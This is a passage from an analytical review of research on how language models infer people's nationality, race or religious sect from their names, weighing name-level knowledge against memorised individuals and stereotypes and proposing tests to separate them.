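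The difference is 1.9 points, and with this many errors, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 2.7. Both methods do far better than picking a wrong nationality at random, which would land in the right region only about 9% of the time. Character patterns learned from about 600 names per nationality are therefore enough to produce near misses as often as the language model does.

A second paper on the same test names confirms this. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026) gives the same breakdown for three classifiers and four ways of prompting a language model. For every method, 38% to 43% of the wrong answers were in the right region. Yet the paper reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to the first paper's. It presents confusion within a region as typical of the classifiers, because such errors make up 20% to 24% of all their answers and only 8% to 13% of the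 language model's. That difference arises because the classifiers make more errors of every kind. Both papers compare shares of all answers, when the relevant comparison is between shares of the wrong answers.

Researchers who study classification into nested categories already take this precaution. *H²EDL* (2026) measures the severity of errors only on wrong predictions, so that the measure doesn't repeat accuracy. On aircraft images, 46.2% of its method's errors named the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for an ordinary classifier of nearly equal accuracy. The similar accuracy makes the two sets of errors more comparable. GPT-4.1-mini and XLM-RoBERTa, however, failed on very different numbers of names, and the 1,831 that GPT-4.1-mini got wrong were probably harder on average. A better comparison would use only the names that both models got wrong.

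The labels also inflate the language model's near misses. Its three most common confusions were calling English people British (67 times), Tamils Indian (60) and the Welsh British (46), which together make up 173 of the 788 near misses. Someone who is English is normally also British, so many of these answers are hardly mistakes. Without these three confusions, the language model's near-miss share falls to 37%, while XLM-RoBERTa's stays above 40% because XLM-RoBERTa made each of them at most 19 times.

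Inoshita also reports that 66.7% of the language model's ten most common confusions stay within a region, compared with 60.0% for XLM-RoBERTa. But 66.7% is not a possible share of ten confusions, and the paper marks seven of the ten as within-region for both models.

Geography is also an imperfect measure of how close two names are. The dataset counts Brazilian and Portuguese as far apart, and Peruvian and Mexican too, although each pair shares a language and many names. Inoshita gives two examples of the model finding the right region, and one is Santokh Singh Matharu, a Kenyan whom the model called Indian. The dataset puts Kenya and India in different regions, so by its own rule this is a far miss. But the name is Punjabi, so "Indian" is a good guess about his ancestry, even though it is wrong about his citizenship.

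### Finer categories and the region anomaly

Inoshita states that the language model's lead narrows as the categories become coarser. The best prompt led the best classifier by 29.5 points on nationalities, 6.1 on regions and 7.4 on continents, so the lead doesn't shrink steadily. The large drop from nationalities to regions depends on how Inoshita obtained the region answers.

The table compares asking a model for a region directly with asking for a nationality and looking up its region. It includes the prompting methods and classifiers from both papers. In "Namesakes", the second paper's new method, the model first lists famous people with the same or a similar name. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

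| Method | Region asked directly | Region looked up from nationality |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 68.2 | 67.4 |
| CANINE | 68.3 | 67.1 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| Zero-shot | 71.5 | 86.2 |
| Chain-of-thought | 69.7 | 82.8 |
| Self-consistency | 71.0 | 86.1 |
| Self-reflection | 75.1 | 87.0 |
| Namesakes | 85.7 | 89.1 |

With looked-up regions, the language model keeps a wide lead, which is proportionally about the same as its lead on nationalities. With zero-shot prompting, it made 43% as many nationality errors as XLM-RoBERTa (1,831 against 4,242) and 42% as many region errors (1,043 against 2,499). The lead in percentage points is smaller for regions because both models make fewer errors on them. So these figures don't show that the language model's knowledge is especially useful for fine distinctions.

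The direct region scores are oddly low. Zero-shot prompting got 75.9% of nationalities right but only 71.5% of regions, even though knowing a person's nationality is enough to work out the region. Inoshita suggests a ceiling effect, meaning that the model was already so good that it had little room to improve, but that doesn't explain why it scored lower on regions than on nationalities.

The region labels probably explain part of the gap, because definitions of "Northern Europe" vary. Even two lists from the Dutch statistics office, CBS, differ. *Regions of Europe* includes the United Kingdom, Ireland, Norway and the Baltic states, while *European countries* puts the United Kingdom and Ireland in Western Europe and the Baltic states in Eastern Europe. Inoshita's Northern Europe contains only one nationality. Under the broader definition it would contain eight: British, English, Welsh, Irish,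 Norwegian, Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian. The seven that Inoshita places elsewhere account for about 560 test names, or 7.4% of the total. If the model put all of them in Northern Europe, that would explain half of the 14.7-point difference between the two ways of getting a region. The dataset also counts Egyptians as Middle Eastern rather than African, which could cause similar mismatches.

The classifiers' results fit this explanation. The classifiers learned the dataset's regional borders from thousands of examples, and they do slightly better when they predict the region directly. Few-shot prompting gave the language model one example per region, which is too few to show where the borders are.

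Labels may not be the whole explanation. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that classify images of living things. These models often get the most specific category right and a broader one wrong, even though a species' place in the biological hierarchy is much less open to dispute than the boundary of Northern Europe. A model can evidently store a specific fact without reliably inferring what follows from it.

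That matters for Inoshita's claim about structured knowledge. If the model first identified a cultural sphere and then narrowed it down to a country, asking for the sphere should be easier than asking for the country, and guiding the model from continent to region to country should do little harm. But least-to-most prompting, which guides the model this way, scored 61.9%, the lowest of the six prompts. Inoshita attributes this to early mistakes that carry over to later steps. Mismatched labels would cause such mistakes, because a model that places an English name in Northern Europe can no longer choose "English". Asking the model to reason explicitly about sounds and suffixes also lowered its accuracy, from 75.9% to 70.9%.

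These results suggest that the model links names to nationalities fairly directly. They don't rule out structured knowledge, because a person may know that a name is Estonian without knowing which region a particular dataset puts Estonia in. A researcher could test this by listing each region's nationalities in the prompt and asking for the region again. If accuracy rose to about 86%, the model's unfamiliarity with the dataset's regions would explain the gap. If it stayed near 72%, the model would be failing to draw a simple inference from what it knows.

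### Rarer nationalities

To test how well the methods perform on rare nationalities, Inoshita ranked the 99 nationalities by their number of training names and divided them into three groups of 33. With zero-shot prompting, accuracy was 79.4% in the most frequent group, 74.7% in the middle one and 72.5% in the least frequent. XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 48.1% to 44.9% and 37.2%, while the SVM's stayed between 47% and 49% across all three.

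Because of the 800-name cap, these groups barely measure rarity. In Park's counts, only 19 of the 99 nationalities had fewer than 800 names. All 66 nationalities in the upper two groups therefore contributed exactly 800 names, as did 14 of the 33 in the lowest group, and the other 19 averaged about 600. Two thirds of the language model's decline occurs between the upper two groups, whose training counts are identical, so something other than those counts must explain that part of the decline.

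The cap also undermines Inoshita's explanation of a classifier error. XLM-RoBERTa often misclassified Peruvians and Ecuadorians as Mexicans, which Inoshita attributes to Mexicans being frequent in the training data. But Peruvian, Ecuadorian and Mexican names all reached the cap, so the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each.

For a language model, a nationality is rare if it seldom appears in the model's pre-training text. The length of a training list the model never used doesn't measure that. Park's original counts would be a better guide, since they range from 241,772 Americans to 500 Hondurans among the nationalities in the test. The test omits the rarest nationalities, because Inoshita excluded 74 of Park's 173 for having too few names, including Bhutanese (144 training names) and Lao (26).

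The premise still has some force. The lowest group includes Hondurans, Namibians and Qataris, and the 72.5% score on that group is well above any classifier's. A model with only crude stereotypes of a few prominent nations would do much worse, unless it had memorized the individual people.

### Why the gap can't exclude stereotypes

Inoshita notes that nobody knows whether language models use world knowledge for this task or match superficial patterns. The study measures accuracy in several ways, but none of its tests distinguishes between the two. Of the four questions that can separate knowledge from stereotype, it addresses only whether the associations are true. It doesn't collect probabilities, add facts about the person, or test any trait besides nationality and the corresponding region or continent.

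The study therefore didn't measure stereotypes, and its performance gap can't rule them out. If the model was working from the names and not from memory of the people, its 76% accuracy among 99 nearly balanced options means its associations can't be mostly false. In that case, stereotypes in Blum's narrow sense can't be the main source of its answers. But its associations could usually point to the right country and still be too strong, or the model could keep applying them to someone it had been told was an exception.

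The direction of the model's errors shows why accuracy isn't enough to tell world knowledge from stereotype. In all ten of its most common confusions, the model replaced a smaller group with a larger one, such as Welsh with British, Uruguayan with Argentine, Belarusian with Russian, and Jamaican with American. XLM-RoBERTa's common confusions also included replacing larger groups with smaller ones, such as German with Austrian and Czech with Slovak. A well-informed guesser might make the same errors as the language model. There are far more Americans than Welsh people, so "American" is a sensible answer for a Welshman called Jordan Williams if the guesser isn't told that the test has equal numbers of each. But a model that chose the most prominent country whenever a name looked English, Spanish or Slavic would also make these errors.

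Inoshita acknowledges three limits. The study tested only one language model, so others might behave differently. All the names were in Roman letters, although Chinese characters or Arabic script would give stronger clues. And each name had only one correct answer, even if several nationalities share the name. Inoshita recommends that future studies accept several answers or score probability distributions, which would also be a step towards measuring exaggeration.

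A result in *NameBERT* bears more directly on stereotypes, although the paper had a different aim. *NameBERT* had too few names for 57 countries, so it used GPT-5 to invent about 5,000 realistic ones for each and added most of them to the training data. If the invented names resembled real ones, the classifier should have become much better at recognising real people from those countries. Its accuracy for the smaller countries rose from 28.2% to 77.3% on a test that mixed real and invented names, but only from 48.2% to 50.5% on real names alone.

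The classifier had mainly learned to recognise names that GPT-5 invents, as one would expect if GPT-5 produces a narrow, typical selection of each country's names. The prompt could also explain this result. It told GPT-5 not to repeat any first or last name more than three times, so the invented lists couldn't reproduce how common the most popular names are. University addresses also mislabel some of the real people, which limits how far any method can improve. Comparing the invented names with a national register, without the rule against repetition, would show whether GPT-5 represents a country's names accurately or exaggerates the typical ones.

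## Whether the model remembers the person

Individual recall, where the model remembers the particular person, could explain the performance gap without name-level knowledge or stereotypes. Inoshita's test gives the model plenty of opportunities for such recall.

### A test set made of biographies

Park took both the names and the nationality labels from English Wikipedia's biographies, so each test question and its answer come from the same source. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.1-mini's training data, but the data very probably include Wikipedia and some of the many sites that copy it.

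If a name is in Wikipedia, as Angela Merkel's is, Park's software looks up the person's nationality and reports it with a probability of 1.0. It runs the trained network only on other names, such as Jing Xu, for which it gives an 86% chance of being Chinese and a 10% chance of being Taiwanese. Users can therefore tell whether an answer came from a lookup or from the spelling, whereas a language model's answer looks the same in both cases.

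### Asking the model for namesakes

Inoshita's second paper uses recall on purpose. Its "Namesakes" method is a system called LAMA (LLM Associative Memory Agents), which queries GPT-4.1-mini several times about each name:

1. One prompt asks for up to four real, famous people with this name or a very similar one, and for their nationalities. It tells the model to list only people it is confident exist.
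2. A parallel prompt makes the same request for athletes and entertainers.
3. The program pools the two lists and counts the nationalities. The most frequent one becomes the answer, and recall order breaks ties.
4. If both lists are empty, the program asks for the nationality directly, as in zero-shot prompting.
5. A final prompt fills places two to five of the ranking, which leaves the top answer unchanged.

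LAMA labelled 81.7% of the names correctly, compared with 75.9% for zero-shot prompting. Inoshita also tested the system with parts removed, and in this comparison the full system scored 81.4% and the version without recall scored 75.0%. The recall prompts returned at least one person for about 82% of names. LAMA falls back on the direct question for the rest, so the whole 6.4-point gain comes from the names for which recall returned someone, where the gain averages about 7.8 points.

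Inoshita concludes that the model is more reliable when it recalls concrete examples than when it applies abstract rules about names. Inoshita compares this to a person who sees the name Tanaka, thinks of the politician Kakuei Tanaka and guesses "Japanese". If the model lists *other* people called Tanaka, it is using information about the name. But the list may include the person in the test, in which case the model is recalling the answer. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, or whether the listed people exist. LAMA's output contains full names, so comparing them with the test names would show how often the model listed an exact match.

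The 82% is too high to be the share of people the model correctly remembered. If it had known the nationality of 82% and done as well as the SVM on the rest, LAMA would have scored 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.481, or about 91%. So some of the lists must have contained only namesakes, invented people, or people whose nationality the model got wrong. The model may well have invented some people. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three newer models made-up names and asked whether they recognised a specific person. Despite an instruction not to guess, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed to recognise 20% of them, GPT-5.6 Luna 15% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 5%.

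Removing either recall prompt alone lowered LAMA's score by only 0.2 points. Removing both lowered it much more, which Inoshita attributes to synergy, but redundancy is a simpler explanation. The general prompt doesn't exclude athletes or entertainers, so either prompt can often substitute for the other.

### A hockey player and a footballer

With LAMA's prompt for namesakes, the answer for Santokh Singh Matharu, the Kenyan whom the model called Indian, changed to "Kenyan". His name fits his birthplace, Punjab, then part of British India, but answering "Kenyan" required recalling a fact about his life. He played field hockey for Kenya at the 1964 and 1968 Olympics and died in Nairobi.

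The surname Matharu alone is unlikely to have led the model to "Kenyan". Other well-known people with that surname include a Ugandan hockey player, another Kenyan hockey player, an Indian film director and a British golfer, so no nationality is more common than the others among these four. "Santokh" and "Singh" both suggest India. The model probably remembered the man himself, although it could also have reached "Kenyan" by listing the other Kenyan player first. Similarly, for Carina Damm, self-reflection produced "German", which fits the surname, while LAMA produced the correct answer, "Brazilian".

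These cases also show that direct prompting doesn't always use what the model can recall. LAMA's net gain of 6.4 points means that for at least 6.4% of the names, the direct question gave a wrong answer and the recall prompts led to the right one. If direct answers already used everything the model could recall about a person, the recall prompts should have added very little.

Recall can also replace a good inference with a wrong answer. For the Algerian footballer Riad Hammadou, self-reflection correctly gave "Algerian", but LAMA gave "French". Inoshita attributes errors of this kind to famous namesakes of another nationality. But Hammadou developed as a player at Lille, in France, and spent most of his professional career there, so the model may have recalled the right man and given his club's nationality rather than his own. The paper doesn't list the people the model recalled for his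 name, so either explanation is possible.

### How much recall the gap would require

A short calculation shows how many people the model would need to remember for recall to explain its whole lead over the SVM. Let *r* be the share of test people whose nationality it remembers. Suppose it is always right about them and does exactly as well as the SVM on everyone else. Then

$$0.759 = r + (1 - r) \times 0.481, \qquad r = \frac{0.759 - 0.481}{1 - 0.481} \approx 0.54.$$

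If the model remembered about 54% of the people, or roughly 4,000 of the 7,534, it would need no better information about names than an SVM gets from 60,277 examples.

The result depends on three assumptions, one of which is that a model always gives the right label to a person it remembers. But a model may remember a Welsh politician perfectly and still answer "British". Even for very famous people they recognised, the models in Wang and Song's study gave a country of residence that matched the reference data only about 87% of the time, partly because many of these people live and work in several countries.

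The calculation also assumes that the model is no better than the SVM at names whose bearers it doesn't remember. That is probably too pessimistic, given how few training names the SVM had. Finally, it assumes that the SVM would score 48.1% on those names, as it does on the whole test. If they are harder than average, the required share rises.

The table relaxes the assumptions about accuracy. Each entry is the share of people the model would have to remember to score 75.9%.

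| Accuracy on people it doesn't remember | Always right about remembered people | Right about 87% of remembered people |
|---|---|---|
| 48.1% (the SVM's score) | 54% | 71% |
| 60% | 40% | 59% |
| 70% | 20% | 35% |

If the model scores 70% on people it doesn't remember, most of its lead over the SVM comes from the names, and recall adds only a few points. The overall accuracy is the same in every cell, so we can't tell from it which cell is closest to the truth.

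*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) offers some points of comparison for judging whether 54% is realistic. Li and Shi asked 36 models what they knew about thousands of people, projects and products, giving each name with a short description. A model got credit only for a specific correct fact that nobody could guess from the name or the description, and nationality didn't count. On average, 12% of the models recognised a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 40% recognised a working researcher, and more than 95% recognised a Nobel laureate.

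Wikipedia's biographies range from heads of state to footballers who played only a few matches, so the share for Inoshita's test could be above or below 54%. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model and probably remembers less about obscure people than the largest models. But a nationality is easier to remember than a distinctive fact. A model that remembered only "Kenyan hockey player" for Matharu would fail Li and Shi's test if the description already mentioned hockey, but it would pass Inoshita's.

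### Earlier attempts to separate recall from guessing

Researchers studying factual memory had the opposite problem. They wanted to measure recall, and informative names interfered with the measurement. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) tested whether models such as BERT, an early language model from Google, could complete sentences stating facts. Its benchmark, LAMA, is unrelated to Inoshita's system of the same name. The paper warned that the models trained on more of Wikipedia might have seen more of the test sentences.

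Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, showed that BERT could also do well on this benchmark without knowing the facts. They imagine a quiz contestant who says that the actor Jean Marais was a native speaker of French, but whose answer seems less impressive after they say that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, spoke Italian. BERT made the same mistake about Ceccaldi. It also answered Spanish for the French-speaking actor Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

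Poerner and colleagues then removed questions that a model could answer by guessing from the name. First, they deleted questions whose answer appeared in the subject's name, such as who produces the Fiat Multipla. Next, for questions about people, they asked BERT in which country, city or language each part of the name was common, and deleted the question if the correct answer was among BERT's top three for either part. This removed 56% of the nationality questions. Across all types of question, the smaller BERT model's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after the second.

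The remaining questions weren't much harder in themselves. A version of BERT that received a code for the particular person or thing in place of the name scored 28.2% on them, compared with 29.1% on the full set. BERT's larger drop was therefore mostly due to the loss of helpful names.

The filter can also be used in reverse, to detect recall in nationality tests. If a model associates neither "Carina" nor "Damm" with Brazil but answers "Brazilian" for the full name, it has probably remembered her. This test can mistake inference for recall, because a full name can suggest a nationality that neither part suggests alone. For example, a Spanish first name with a Japanese surname suggests Peru, which has a large Japanese community.

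In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) extended the doubt from names to the wording of questions. In the original benchmark, a few answers are correct very often. They built a second set of questions in which each possible answer was correct equally often, and the larger BERT model's score fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Its five most frequent answers to each type of question still made up 52% of its output, though the five most frequent correct answers covered only 8% of cases. Scores also depended heavily on wording. For citizenship, the template "x is y citizen" scored 0%, while "x returned to y" scored 43.6% because it happened to elicit countries that were often correct. Cao and colleagues call BERT's method "guided guessing", in which the prompt determines most of the answer and the subject shifts it somewhat.

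This objection is weaker against Inoshita's result because the test is nearly balanced, so a model that ignored the names would score only about 1%. BERT is also far weaker than current models, so its scores don't show how much they remember. But comparing answers with and without the name is still useful for finding a model's default nationality.

Recall can affect answers about people the model has never encountered. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave several early models text that ended in a first name and examined the next word. The largest GPT-2 model gave "Trump" a probability of 71% after "Donald" alone, and still 34% when the sentence introduced Donald as the writer's best friend. The effect depended on the training text. Given only a first name, the same GPT-2 model, trained on web pages, completed the names of 51% of the people in a list of news figures,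 while GPT, trained on fiction, completed none.

The famous bearer also influenced what GPT-2 wrote about the name. Its continuations of "Donald is a" were easy to distinguish from those for other men's names and were more negative than average, so someone else called Donald could be given associations that belong to one politician. In that case the model is neither recalling the right person nor using reliable knowledge of the name. It may have made the same mistake with Hammadou by taking his nationality from a namesake.

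Newer models seem less prone to this, at least when a prompt tells them to stick to a text. Wang and Song wrote short texts about 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia biographies, leaving out occupation, age and country. One said that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. The correct answer was that the text didn't say, but GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's remembered occupation in 17.0% of cases and country in 6.8%. It never did so for people who shared only a first name or only a surname with the famous person. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did so for any name. All three models had recognised at least 93% of the famous people, so a model that can identify someone won't necessarily use what it knows about them. A nationality prompt doesn't restrict the model to a text, so recall probably plays a larger part there.

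Whether a model can recall a fact about a person also depends on the form of the name. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same factual questions about the same people and things under different names. Most small changes to how a name was written, such as removing the full stops from "J. M. Coetzee", made little difference. Aliases and abbreviations changed the result much more often. One model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Memories weren't tied to a single form, however, since the total number of times a person or thing appeared in the training text, under any name, helped to predict accuracy beyond what the frequency of the form in the question predicted.

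Inoshita's test uses article titles, which are usually the best-known form of a name and so make recall easy. Replacing them with full birth names would separate recall of the person from inference based on the name itself. "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" contains much more evidence of a Portuguese-speaking country than "Pelé", but is less familiar as a name for the footballer. A model that works from the name should do better with the long form, and one that relies on recall should do worse.

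### Tests that remove recall

The clearest test uses people with no public biography, such as ordinary voters whose records don't circulate on the web. The model has never read about them, so its accuracy must come from the name and any context in the prompt. But private people differ from celebrities in their occupations, ages and family histories, so a difference in accuracy between the two groups measures recall alone only if the researcher matches them on nationality and on how informative their names are.

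People who became known after a model's training ended are easier to compare with Inoshita's sample. A researcher could collect new Wikipedia biographies, apply the same labelling rule and pick the same number of people per nationality. If zero-shot accuracy stayed near 76%, recall could not have contributed much to the original result. A fall towards 48% would suggest that recall had contributed most of the model's lead over the SVM, provided the SVM's accuracy held steady on the new names. The article's date isn't enough to show that someone was unknown during training, because a footballer whose article appeared this year may have been in match reports for a decade. The researcher would have to search for earlier mentions and exclude people who had many.

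Instead of searching for new people, a researcher can exchange surnames among test people of the same nationality. Each first name and surname keeps its link to the country, but the full name usually no longer belongs to anyone famous. Some combinations will be unnatural. For example, giving Matharu's surname to a Kenyan with a Luo first name mixes two communities that rarely share names. Running the SVM on the same combinations would show how much of any drop in accuracy comes from this mixing, since the SVM has no memory of individual people.

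Another approach keeps the original names and sorts them by whether the model can identify the bearer. Page views are a convenient measure of fame, but only a rough guide to whether the model remembers someone. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) treats a fact as probably memorised if its subject's Wikipedia article averages more than 1,000 views, and looks for guesses only among less popular subjects. Among Wang and Song's very famous people, however, the number of views made no reliable difference to how often GPT-5.6 Luna filled in a remembered occupation. How long the attention lasted did make a difference. The rate was 31 points higher than for made-up names among people with sustained attention, but only 7 points higher among those with a single month of fame.

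Li and Shi's open question is a better way to sort names than asking the model whether it knows someone, because the model has to produce a fact that the researcher can check. When Li and Shi had models choose which of two names they recognised better, the choices followed how widely known the names were among all the models, but had almost no relation to the knowledge that particular model had demonstrated.

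Even a good sorting method can mislead if models recognise people of some nationalities more often than others. In Li and Shi's sample of computer science faculty, models recognised 64% of those in the United States, 33% of those in China and 26% of those in India. In a nationality test, the unrecognised group would therefore contain a different mix of countries from the recognised group, and some countries have more distinctive names than others. The test has to compare recognised and unrecognised people of the same nationality.

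The easiest option is to change the prompt. Wang and Song added a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure, which reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's use of remembered facts to zero. Adding the reminder to Inoshita's prompt would show how much accuracy depends on treating the name as that of a known person. A fall in accuracy could have another cause, though, because the reminder can also make a model rely too little on other evidence. In Wang and Song's texts, pronouns indicated each person's gender, yet GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender fell from 85.9% to 77.7% with the reminder. Made-up names could serve as a control, since any loss of accuracy on those can't come from suppressed memories of a real person.

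## Evidence that models know which groups bear a name

Two studies have tested language models mostly on ordinary voters, whom a model is unlikely to have memorised as individuals. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, January 2026) compared six language models with BISG on voters in Florida and North Carolina. In October, Dasanaike extended the comparison to 35 models and added tests for memorisation.

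The October paper derives several predictions from the idea that models learn about names in pre-training:

- First and middle names should help, and so should rare surnames.
- The method should work outside Western countries without further training.
- Accuracy should be high where a group's names are distinctive and low where groups share naming customs.
- Labelled examples should add little for capable models and more for small ones.

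Confirming these predictions wouldn't rule out stereotypes, since a caricature of each group would also work best on distinctive names.

### Voters in the United States

The main samples contain 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with 2,500 from each of four racial groups. The table gives the percentage of Florida voters whose race each method labelled correctly. BISG needs a location, so it has no results for names alone.

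| Input | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | BISG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name and county | 83.8 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| Full name only | 82.8 | 69.7 | – |
| Surname and county | 76.0 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| Surname only | 69.7 | 58.4 | – |

In the January paper, Gemini scored 83.8% using the whole name, 15.6 points more than the 68.2% standard BISG scored using only the surname. When both had the surname and county, Gemini's lead was 7.8 points, so half of the original gap came from giving Gemini more of the name. First and middle names help BISG even more than they help Gemini. When both had full names, Gemini's lead was 5.8 points in Florida and 5.1 in North Carolina.

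BISG has its own advantage in the full-name comparison. According to Dasanaike and Imai, its extra name tables come from the voter files of six Southern states. Few states record race at registration, so those six very probably include Florida and North Carolina, and the tables may contain many of the test voters.

Gemini was also unusually good. With only the surname and county, three of the six models in the main comparison did worse than standard BISG in each state. One of the three was GPT-4.1 mini, which beat every trained classifier by a wide margin in Inoshita's test. With full names and counties, it scored 7.5 points below BISG in Florida and identified only 48.9% of Black voters correctly. Guessing the race of voters is a different task from guessing the nationality of people on Wikipedia, and BISG is a stronger baseline than a classifier with 600 training names per nationality.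 Still, we would expect this kind of reversal if recall and weak baselines had contributed to the model's success on Wikipedia names.

Gemini's lead over BISG with full names came from classifying Black and Asian voters more accurately. In Florida, it correctly classified 81.7% of Black voters, compared with 67.0% for BISG, and 72.8% of Asian voters, compared with 60.4%. BISG did slightly better on White and Hispanic voters.

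### How a balanced sample penalises BISG

BISG relies on local population shares, which are a poor guide to a racially balanced sample. If a name is equally common among Black and White people in a county that is 70% White and 20% Black, about 78% of its Black and White bearers there are White, so BISG predicts "White" and is usually right. In a balanced sample, half of the voters with that name are Black, so the same prediction is right only half the time.

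A rough correction is possible because accuracy within each group doesn't depend on the size of the groups. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) report in *Who Gets Counted?* that North Carolina's voter file is 69.2% White, 21.5% Black, 4.4% Hispanic and 1.9% Asian. Weighting each method's accuracy on the four groups by these shares gives 83.4% for Gemini, 77.1% for standard BISG and 85.9% for BISG with full names. This moves Gemini from 5.1 points ahead of the full-name version to about 2.5 points behind it.

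A balanced sample still works for testing whether a model can tell the groups' names apart, because it gives every group the same weight. But the reweighted figures matter more for labeling the actual electorate. Replacing BISG's population shares with equal ones would have given a cleaner comparison of how much each method gets from the names.

### Thirty-five models and some extra inputs

The October paper also tested 35 models on 2,000 voters from each of four states, adding Alabama and South Carolina. Thirty of them beat standard BISG in all four states, including eleven whose weights anyone can download. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, beat BISG with full names in all four. No model known to have fewer than 100 billion parameters beat that version in any state.

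Models with greater general ability were not reliably more accurate on names. GPT-6 Luna scored below the much older GPT-4o in every state. Longer reasoning raised some models' accuracy by two or three points but lowered that of four OpenAI models by between 12 and 40 points, mostly because they labelled too many voters White.

Adding the county raised Gemini's accuracy in Florida by only 1.0 point when the model had the full name, compared with 6.3 points when it had only the surname. In January, Dasanaike tested other inputs on 300 Florida voters. Party registration raised the number classified correctly by six (2.0 points) and age raised it by one, while gender lowered it by two and supplying everything at once made no difference. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. The 300 voters also seem unrepresentative, since standard BISG scored 79.8% on them and 68.2% on the full sample.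 Using party registration would also be a problem for anyone studying how race relates to party, because the race labels would then depend partly on party.

### Tests for memorised voters

A model that had read a voter file in training could repeat the race recorded next to each name. This is a real possibility because North Carolina offers its file as a free download. Dasanaike ran four tests for such memorization.

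North Carolina's voter file is free to download, while Florida releases its file only on request, Alabama charges about $37,000, and South Carolina restricts bulk access. If Gemini 3.0 Flash had memorised voter records, its lead over standard BISG should be largest in North Carolina. The lead was 10.5 points there, 12.8 in Florida, 10.0 in Alabama and 10.8 in South Carolina. Companies also sell voter data, so the other three files could have reached the training text too, but they would hardly be as widely copied as a free download.

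People who registered in 2025 can't be in a North Carolina voter file from before then. Gemini labelled 81.8% of 400 such voters correctly, compared with 84.5% of 400 who had registered by 2010. The 95% interval for the difference (2025 group minus earlier group) runs from about −8 to +3 points, so the test rules out a large effect of memorisation but not a moderate one.

Pipal and colleagues ran a larger version with three other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct for 81.5% of voters who registered after its training data ended and 82.6% of those who registered earlier, and the interval for the difference ran from −5.0 to +2.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B did slightly better on the later voters. A late registration date shows only that a person was missing from North Carolina's earlier voter file, and someone who has just moved there may already be in another state's file. New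 voters also tend to be younger, and first names change between generations, so the two groups differ in more than whether the models could have seen their records in training.

Dasanaike randomly recombined surnames with first and middle names within each racial group, producing 2,000 full names per state that belong to no voter in the files. Gemini's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 84.5% in North Carolina and from 83.2% to 84.2% in Florida, so it evidently doesn't need to have seen the full name.

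The rise probably comes from the shuffling itself. Suppose 80% of Asian voters have a typically Asian first name and surname, the other 20% have two English names, and the model needs only one typically Asian name to answer "Asian". It will recognise 80% of the real voters. After shuffling, only 4% have two English names (0.2 × 0.2), so it will recognise 96%. Gemini's accuracy on Asian voters did rise by about four points in both states. Because shuffling makes the names easier to classify, it could hide a small loss from the model having no memory of the shuffled names. The test also never combines a Black voter's first name with an Asian voter's surname, so it doesn't show how the model handles conflicting clues.

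**Rare surnames.** Gemini's accuracy didn't fall on rare surnames. It correctly classified 86.5% of voters whose surnames are missing from the census list, compared with 82.6% of those whose surnames have at least 20,000 bearers. Standard BISG scored 42.9% on the missing surnames, but it has only geography to use for them, so its gap with Gemini mostly reflects that limitation. Gemini's result may be partly because more of the voters with unlisted surnames are Hispanic, and Gemini does well on Hispanic names. Dasanaike and Imai found that about 31% of these voters in the two states' files are Hispanic, compared with 10% of the rest.

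Dasanaike takes the result as evidence against memorisation. It is good evidence against a memorised list of common surnames but weaker evidence against memorised individuals, because someone with a rare name has fewer namesakes and may be easier for a model to memorise. A surname with fewer than 100 bearers in the United States may also be common in India or Peru, and therefore in the training text.

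Further evidence comes from a task that involves no individuals. Chasalow and colleagues had Gemini models list surnames typical of each group, then combined the lists with data on where the groups live. The results were about as accurate as BISG with census tables, and the method even worked for Chinese and Japanese residents in the 1900 census. The lists must therefore contain a good deal of correct information about names, though the results don't show that they are accurate by themselves, because the geographic data correct some of their mistakes.

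Local elected officials provide a contrast with voters because the web contains plenty of text about them. On 1,000 officials, Gemini scored 90.4% with the name and city but 81.4% with the name alone, a drop of nine points. For Florida voters, removing the county lowered the score by one point. A name and a city can identify a politician, so recall may explain much of the difference, although a city is also more informative than a county. Dasanaike argues against recall because Gemini's lead over standard BISG was smaller for officials than for voters. But about 65% of the officials are White, and BISG does better in such a sample, which could shrink Gemini's lead even if Gemini recalled some of the officials.

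Memory of individuals can't be the main source of the answers about ordinary American voters. Even if Gemini's accuracy fell by eight points, the largest loss consistent with the registration test, it would still be about 77%, compared with 25% for guessing among four equal groups. The model therefore has knowledge about the names themselves. These tests can't rule out that it overstates what the names indicate, because they all score a single label.

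### Sects in Lebanon and castes in India

Lebanon's voter file records each person's religious sect. Dasanaike took 500 voters from each of the seven largest sects and asked six models to identify each voter's sect from their name and region. Gemini 3.0 Flash labelled 66.5% of voters correctly and the other five models labelled between 44.6% and 55.5% correctly, compared with 14% for guessing. As predicted, Gemini did best on the sect with the most distinctive names, the Armenian Orthodox (97.2%), and worst on Greek Catholics (34.2%), whose names resemble those of other Christians.

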